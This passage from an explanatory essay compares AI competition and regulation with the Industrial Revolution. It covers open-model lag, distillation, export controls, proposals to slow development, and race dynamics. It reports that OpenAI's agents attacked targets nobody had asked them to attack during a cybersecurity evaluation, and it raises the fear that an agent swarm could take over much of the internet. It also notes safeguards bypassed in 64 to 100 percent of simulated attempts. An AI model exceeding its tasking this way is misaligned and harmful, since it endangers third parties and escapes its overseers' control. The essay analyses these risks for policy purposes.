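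Open models also fall further behind closed ones on longer tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

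Later cybersecurity results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, matched the closed Claude model from June on three new simulations.

Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks it has held steady at about six months, though he expected American companies' much larger budgets to have widened it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is shrinking quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved from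 one era to the next, and was about eight and a half months for reasoning models and between five and six months for the agents that followed.

Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each era. Epoch AI, which compares models every day, found a slightly longer lag in 2026 than before. The safest conclusion is that open models have stayed within a year of the closed frontier, usually three to eight months behind it.

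### The models that nobody outside can test

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but developers often finish training a model months before releasing it and may use it in their own research in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. They also consider a case in which Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

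Followers have unreleased models too, so the hidden part of the lead is the leader's release delay minus the follower's. The real lead is the public lag plus this difference. For example, if the public lag is four months and the leader waits 114 days to release a model while the follower waits one month, the real lead is almost seven months. If both wait equally long, the real lead equals the public lag. A leader that delays a release for safety reasons increases the hidden part of its lead if it keeps using the model internally.

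A developer can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, they concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities, and that attackers could get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged the model highly capable.

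### How methods leave a laboratory

Rivals can learn some methods from publications. Frontier developers now publish less than they used to, but many Chinese developers still describe their work openly and build on one another's. Lambert thinks this openness could let them agree on new standards and spread breakthroughs faster than American companies do. It also helps the leaders, who can read the same papers and study the same open models.

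People carry methods between companies, as Holker and Slater did. They can also do it without changing jobs. Lambert describes Silicon Valley as a place where researchers go home and discuss the latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. A researcher who knows which of twenty expensive experiments worked can spare a competitor from running the other nineteen.

But researchers also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the leaders can afford to hire the followers' best people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. British mechanics, by contrast, had an incentive to leave the leading country, because foreign employers often offered them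 more than they could earn at home.

A follower can also learn from a leader's product by sending the leading model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice known in the industry as distillation. A model's answers contain a good deal of what makes it useful, whereas Arkwright's customers could not learn how to build a spinning frame from a piece of yarn. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models.

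How much of a leader's ability a student model acquires depends on the student's size. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition test. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The leader can also refuse to sell its best model, but it then loses the revenue.

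Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. The public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a company may not notice a theft or may not announce it.

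Someone who stole a model's weights would still need enough chips to run it. They also couldn't tell from the weights how the company trained the model, so they could use and adapt it but would fall behind again when the company released a better one. Stealing weights is therefore more like smuggling out a finished machine than recruiting its designer.

Rivals can also rediscover a method. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A leader can't sell a new ability without revealing that it exists, and Epoch AI compares the effect to that of the first four-minute mile, since researchers try harder once somebody has shown that a goal is achievable.

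The shortest lags suggest that followers do much of their work before the leader releases anything. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so it probably did not start from scratch after that model's release. It may have learned some of the methods earlier from papers or conversations, found them independently, or quickly improved a model it had already trained. Tighter secrecy at Anthropic would have prevented only some of this.

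### Can export controls on chips preserve a lead?

A company gains little from knowing a method it can't afford to apply. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute.

The size of the lag suggests how much followers have made up for this. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a company with a tenth of Anthropic's budget spends what Anthropic spent 20 months ago. If compute were all that mattered, the company would be 20 months behind. To be only four months behind, it must match Anthropic's results from four months ago with about a sixth of the compute Anthropic used then. For a ten-month lag, the fraction is about a third.

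This is a rough calculation, since companies also spend compute on serving customers, and chip prices change. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. Followers also benefit from methods the leader did not have 20 months ago, which may explain much of the saving.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to preserve this gap. The controls resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery more than its ban on emigration. They should prevent copying better than the machinery ban did, because a good mechanic could examine a spinning machine and build another, while a company that takes apart an advanced chip still can't make one without a factory and equipment that very few firms can supply.

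But the controls have some of the old weaknesses. Officials must decide which chips are powerful enough to ban, and Nvidia has designed slower versions for the Chinese market. The rules on these versions have changed repeatedly. Epoch AI reports that official exports of one of them, the H20, paused after the United States tightened its controls, but that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

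Smugglers also get around the controls. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that they sent more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. The computing power of those chips equals roughly a tenth of what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025, and the chips are far fewer than the millions needed to catch up with the American hyperscalers.

Restrictions may also help a foreign industry grow. The British machine makers who opposed the export ban warned that foreigners would build what they could not buy. During the pause in Nvidia's sales, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by its chips' rated speed. But China was already trying to develop its own chips, so the controls may only have sped up Huawei's growth.

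So far, the controls seem to have limited Chinese developers' compute without stopping them from following closely. China's share of the world's compute has fallen. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap in AI between the two countries may actually be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years, because China may learn to make enough good chips of its own.

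### What is a four-month lead worth?

The advantage a four-month lead gives depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability is 2^(lead / doubling time) times its rival's. The table shows this ratio for three leads.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.12 times | 1.41 times | 4 times |
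| 4 months | 1.26 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 10 months | 1.78 times | 5.7 times | 1,024 times |

Britain's much longer leads gave it a surprisingly small advantage by this measure. In an economy growing by 1.5 percent a year per person, a 19-year lead gives an advantage of 1.33 times, only slightly more than a four-month lead gives if AI capability doubles every year. Britain's advantage in cotton spinning alone was far larger, but spinning was a small part of the economy.

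The lag can therefore stay the same while the gap in capability grows. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and was four to seven months behind, a shorter lag than in 2025, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A lead becomes decisive if the leader can use it to overpower its rivals or to stop them from ever catching up. Even a lead of sixteen times the capability may not last long enough for that. Suppose that two developers are equally capable until the leader begins doubling its capability every month. After six months it has improved 64-fold and stops improving because it has run out of chips. The follower makes the same gains four months later. The leader is more than ten times ahead for a little over three months, and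 four months after it stops, the two are equal again. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to act during those few months.

The outcome changes if the follower also improves more slowly. Suppose the leader doesn't run out of chips and doubles its capability every month, while the follower starts four months late and doubles only every two months. A year after the leader began, it is 256 times as capable as the follower, and the lag has grown from four months to eight. Improving more slowly is therefore much more dangerous to a follower than starting late.

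A difference in compute could cause that. If AI systems do most of the research, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap even if each side's share of compute stayed the same. The leader could also keep its best model for its own research, so that nobody else could train on its answers, but it would then have to pay for its compute without revenue from that model.

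The advantage may well be smaller than the table suggests. Capability has no natural unit, so the doubling times are assumptions. If "16 times as capable" means having 16 times as many equally good researchers, research output might be only three times as high (16 to the power of 0.4, the exponent from the earlier discussion of duplicated work). The leader may also need factories, weapons or customers to turn its research into power over others, and four months is too short to build many factories.

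Other frontier developers are also much closer behind the leader than open models are. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. If a rival's next release usually ends a company's lead, then even with capability doubling every month, the leader would get only about three times as capable as its rival before losing that lead.

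Short leads matter most where software can do the whole job. The defenders who had exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview for several months could find and fix thousands of flaws, and an attacker with the same head start could have exploited them. Even a follower's model can do serious damage when defenders are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

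## Are a few AI developers easier to slow down or regulate than thousands of inventors?

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its machines and mechanics at home, but it made no general attempt to stop people from improving the machines. If it had tried, it would have had trouble finding anything to control. Mechanics built looms and engines from iron, wood and brass, which had many other uses. An official visiting a workshop could not easily have told whether the owner was repairing a machine or inventing one. Watt's patent gave one firm legal control of the separate condenser, but not of waterwheels, spinning frames or machine tools.

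Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament sided with the owners. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and soldiers helped put down the movement.

A hostile government could have stopped invention only within its own borders. Joel Mokyr thinks this mattered a great deal in Europe, which had many rival states. Caixin's *Nobel Laureate Mokyr on AI, Innovation and the Uneasy Marriage of Tech* (2025) summarises his view that thinkers could escape persecution by moving and states competed for ideas. In China, by contrast, the bursts of innovation under the Tang and Song dynasties later stalled because political priorities changed, even though the country still had plenty of talent.

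A ruler could keep a machine out of one territory for decades without stopping its development elsewhere, as happened with the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once. Weavers feared for their jobs, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned the loom in 1685. But a merchant in Basel, outside the Empire, had already brought one from the Netherlands in the 1660s, and the city built a large industry on it. The ban still had some effect within the Empire, where Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765.

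Mokyr applies the same reasoning to the present. When Aventine asked him about American cuts to science funding, he predicted that innovation would move to other countries, mainly China. He thought innovation overall might slow a little during the move, but would not stop as long as the world was "not a single entity".

Parliament did regulate how people used machines. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. Earlier acts had relied on local magistrates and achieved little, so the 1833 act created four paid inspectors. Four people could not have supervised every inventor in Britain, but they could enter mills, which were large and stayed in one place, and ask how old the children were. Ages were hard to prove, though, before the state began registering births in 1837.

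Such laws could also influence which inventions people adopted. The Alkali Act of 1863 required soda factories to capture at least 95 percent of the hydrochloric acid gas they produced. Manufacturers already knew how to capture the gas by washing it with water in a tower, but many had not done so.

Both laws came decades after the harm began. That may be too late for AI if the most dangerous use of a model happens inside the company that made it, before anyone else has access. Regulators would then have to act on development itself, which was the part of industrial technology that nobody could control.

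### Would five companies keep the same promise?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia met at the White House. No one could have brought together all the people who improved Britain's machinery during the Industrial Revolution. A few AI companies are also easier to monitor, because they need enormous data centres and buy their chips from a handful of suppliers.

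If each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five leading American developers keep it is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. For a dozen developers near the frontier, the chance is 54 percent, and for 750 workshops with the same individual odds, it is about 2 in 100 quadrillion. To match the five developers' 77 percent, each workshop would need a 99.97 percent chance of keeping the agreement.

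The contrast is smaller if an agreement can work despite some cheating. On average, 37 or 38 of the 750 workshops would break it, but they would do only about 5 percent of the work, so invention would still slow greatly. A single cheat among five equal developers would do 20 percent of the work. Unanimity matters most when the aim is to prevent a particular capability altogether, because one developer is enough to create it.

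The assumption of independence matters even more, because the number of companies hardly matters if they all cheat for the same reason. Suppose that companies always keep the agreement in calm conditions, which prevail 90 percent of the time, but that each keeps it only half the time when a race breaks out. Each company's average reliability is still 95 percent, but the chance that all five developers comply is slightly over 90 percent, and the chance that all 750 workshops comply is almost the same.

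AI companies do seem to influence one another. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). Amodei also describes how good practices spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

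A company can also become less likely to slow down when its rivals do, because the more of them slow down, the more it can gain by continuing. If four developers each comply with a probability of 0.95, but the fifth complies with a probability of only 0.7 once it sees the others slowing down, the chance that all five comply falls from 77 to 57 percent. A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown, so we can't tell from the quick support for Amodei's proposal which of these effects is stronger.

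### What the companies have done

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing role in building new AI had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

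Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

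Five companies can negotiate an agreement that 750 could not, but an agreement among five dominant companies to restrict what they sell looks a lot like a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He thinks governments should set the incentives instead of letting the industry police itself.

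The White House meeting later that month produced little outside enforcement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

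In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Reuters reported at the time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had also paused training and evaluation of its top models that month, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. So a developer will sometimes give up several weeks of sales for safety, but OpenAI made this decision itself and could have released the model if its managers had judged the tests differently.

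On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had itself put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

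### Why a six-week delay may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better training methods, so the postponed run will start from a better design. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made research 6 percent faster, for example, the delay would set research back about two and a half days.

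Six weeks can still be commercially expensive, since it is almost as long as the typical gap between releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers care about which model they can buy today, but when AI becomes dangerous depends on how fast research proceeds. The two or three days shrink further if another developer would have reached the same capabilities first.

A waiting period could do more. Under this rule, a developer must wait a set time before using a new frontier model to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The wait applies to each new model, so it repeatedly interrupts the process by which better AI speeds up AI research.

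Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

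The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the compute that developers use for research. This would slow the experiments themselves, so researchers could not make up for a postponed training run by working on something else. Experiments would also be far easier to limit in AI than they would have been in the development of steam engines. John Smeaton could test waterwheels with a scale model, whereas an AI developer needs chips that an inspector can count. The inspector would also need to know how the chips are used, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents.

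### What should a limit measure?

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They do not want development to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

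A limit on AI development needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1 if OpenAI used natural logarithms. A developer that accepted a loss limit of, say, 0.70 would train no model below that level until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

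Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure. Developers learn every year to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on training compute permits increasingly capable models. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objects that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A developer could obey a limit on pretraining and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous of the two.

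He also notes that each company tests its models on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. A company whose code is untidy and hard to predict would report a higher loss than a competitor with an equally good model, and could train further before reaching the limit. A shared set of test documents would make the figures comparable, but developers might train on those documents.

Cornish mine owners had an easier task because a bushel of coal was the same at every mine, which let them compare engines from rival engineers. They also paid for the coal, so they had a reason to check. AI developers, by contrast, would be reporting on themselves. Kaplan favours placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, while neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside verification, according to The Rupture Brief.

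Pachocki's proposal is therefore more useful as a first step towards openness than as a limit anyone could enforce now. Even an imperfect measure could reveal a sudden acceleration, such as the one in OpenAI's models in 2026.

### What the laws require

The laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar rules from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In both states the main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

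A threshold this high is practical only because frontier AI is concentrated. It spares small firms the paperwork and still covers the leading American developers. An equivalent rule in industrial Britain would have exempted almost every inventor. But the threshold could also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by learning from a larger company's published weights. Some Chinese developers earn more than $500 million, so the threshold would not exempt them, but a state government may find it hard to enforce its rules against a company with no staff or property in the country.

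New York's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic was spending on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Harm to a company's reputation and the risk that a disclosed failure will be used as evidence in a lawsuit may be stronger incentives to comply.

The European Union has greater powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

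However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption reaches. Under a broad reading, the Act would not cover the months in which a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, which are the months a waiting period is meant to cover. None of the three laws sets a maximum speed or level of capability.

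In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the United States go further and pass a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and broader measures to pace development. He would let the government block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes parts of the plan, including Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. But he considers even the best practices Amodei hopes to spread woefully inadequate, and worries that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages others to race.

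### What more competitors do to a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

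A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and reducing safety makes that win less safe. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), so each team chooses this level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

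If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% |
| 12 | 83% | 86% |
| 750 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

More competitors generally make the race more dangerous. Each has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own victory unsafe. When enmity is low, an extra team can sometimes reduce the danger by making the winner more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies.

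The risk depends on the enmity between teams as well as their number. In the first column, it depends on *n* multiplied by *e*, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. Companies that expected to share in a rival's success, for example through a binding agreement, would have less reason to cut corners even if none of them left the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger, as the table shows for two and five teams. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to have any chance of winning. This is a problem for proposals to publish measures of progress. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But companies need such information to verify a shared limit, so once they agree on one, the benefits of publishing may outweigh the risk.

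The model fits steam engines badly. Trevithick's high-pressure engine didn't end the contest, since other engineers could copy and improve it, and a boiler explosion killed only people nearby. With smaller stakes and no final winner, thousands of engineers could compete without creating the kind of danger the model describes. Whether AI fits better depends on whether the first company to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage. If rivals usually catch up within months and no single accident is catastrophic, the incentive to cut corners is weaker than in the model.

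### Can America slow down without China?

Rival states pose the same problem as rival companies, and Mokyr described this problem in Europe. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which is broadly in line with the lag of open-weight models. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the slowdown could last only about that long before China caught up.

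The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would have the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, the country would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

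Such an agreement looked unlikely in October 2026, when President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). However, Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Concentration makes AI development easier to regulate than the European precedent would suggest. An inventor turned away by one European ruler could try dozens of others, because a workshop was cheap. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and China has the largest share of the rest, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model. The two governments would still have to trust or inspect each other, and other countries could build data centres later.

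### Is the path of technology already fixed?

Some people doubt that anyone can steer technology, even when only a few developers are building it. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, argues in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that inventions appear soon after the knowledge they depend on, no matter who is working on them. On this view, a society that refuses a valuable technology leaves it to others. Mechanize aims to automate work, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its evidence still deserves an answer.

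The main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. Civilisations in the Americas also developed farming, cities and writing without contact with Europe or Asia. The quick appearance of rival AI reasoning models fits the same pattern.

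Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out everything that only one person invented. They also show what happens when several people work on the same problem, not what happens when most of them agree to stop. Suppose equally good teams search independently for a discovery, and one of them will make it after a year on average. If one of 750 teams stops, the expected wait grows by about half a day. If one of five stops, it grows by three months, and if four of the five stop, it grows from one year to five. Individual inventors in Britain were nearly always replaceable, but a frontier developer is less so.

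This example probably overstates the effect of one company leaving, because its researchers could join a competitor and other companies would buy its chips. An agreement that covered all the leading companies would leave fewer others to hire the researchers or buy the chips.

Even if an invention is inevitable in the long run, people can still affect when it arrives and what arrives before it. Mechanize's examples concern whether a technology appears at all, often over decades or centuries. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment. The examples of the telephone and aluminium don't rule out a delay of that length. The order also matters, because software companies are better off if they get AI that finds security flaws before attackers get it, even if both will have it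 eventually.

Mokyr mentions CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer, as an unforeseen harm of invention. Governments agreed to cut CFC production under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which was easier to negotiate and enforce because a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply. But DuPont, the largest of these companies, could expect to sell substitutes, whereas a company that agrees to build less capable AI has no equally profitable product to sell instead.

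## Who chooses the direction of research when few organisations do it?

Technical change has a direction as well as a speed. Engineers with a year to improve a steam engine could make it burn less coal, fit in a boat or explode less often. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that cars could have run on steam or electricity instead of petrol.

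The direction of research in industrial Britain emerged from what thousands of buyers with different needs would pay for, without any single person or organisation choosing it. Cornish mines, where coal was expensive, paid for engines that saved fuel, while Lancashire mills, where coal was cheap, kept their low-pressure engines for decades. An engineer whose idea didn't suit one county or trade could try another.

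Robert Allen's argument about wages and coal is partly about the direction of invention. Suppose a machine replaces three workers and burns two tons of coal a week. Where a worker earns 10 shillings a week and coal costs 5 shillings a ton, the machine saves its owner 20 shillings a week. Where wages are 6 shillings and coal costs 20 shillings a ton, the owner loses 22 shillings a week. Equally clever inventors in the two places would therefore work on different machines.

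Joel Mokyr replies that prices can explain which machines people invented but not how much they invented. Expensive coal is a reason to invent something that saves coal, just as expensive labour is a reason to invent something that saves labour. Expensive coal encouraged invention in Cornwall, which supports his argument. If he is right, changing who pays for research could change its direction a great deal without making it faster or slower.

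### Whose wishes counted in industrial Britain?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a narrow elite also set the direction of technology in Britain. Factory owners chose machines that replaced skilled workers and made the rest easier to supervise. Few workers could vote, and the law restricted trade unions. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that most workers shared in the gains only later in the nineteenth century, when they had more political power and new industries such as the railways needed more labour.

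Wages give this objection some support. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. The choice of machines can't explain the whole gap, because fast population growth and wartime food prices also held down real wages. But a handloom weaver had no way to order a machine that would make weaving skills more valuable. Invention was dispersed among firms, but their owners were still a small and fairly similar group.

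AI developers also have many customers, including people who could not have afforded a steam engine. But each developer offers nearly all of its customers the same general model, so a few managers decide which abilities to train into it. A customer who wants something different can choose among a handful of competitors or adapt an open-weight model.

### Frey's case for decentralised exploration

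Nuclear power illustrates the danger of letting one buyer choose early. Klinger and colleagues describe how military demand locked reactors into a light-water design less suited to civilian use. The economist Paul David called an authority in this position a "blind giant". In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Jeffrey Ding explains that governments often lock in dated technology when they impose standards before they know enough about it.

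The economic historian Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* that breakthroughs need decentralised exploration. He contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, where Soviet planners assigned the projects. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought planners lacked the local knowledge that decisions depend on. Planners could manage standardised production, but they struggled when nobody yet knew which technology would work.

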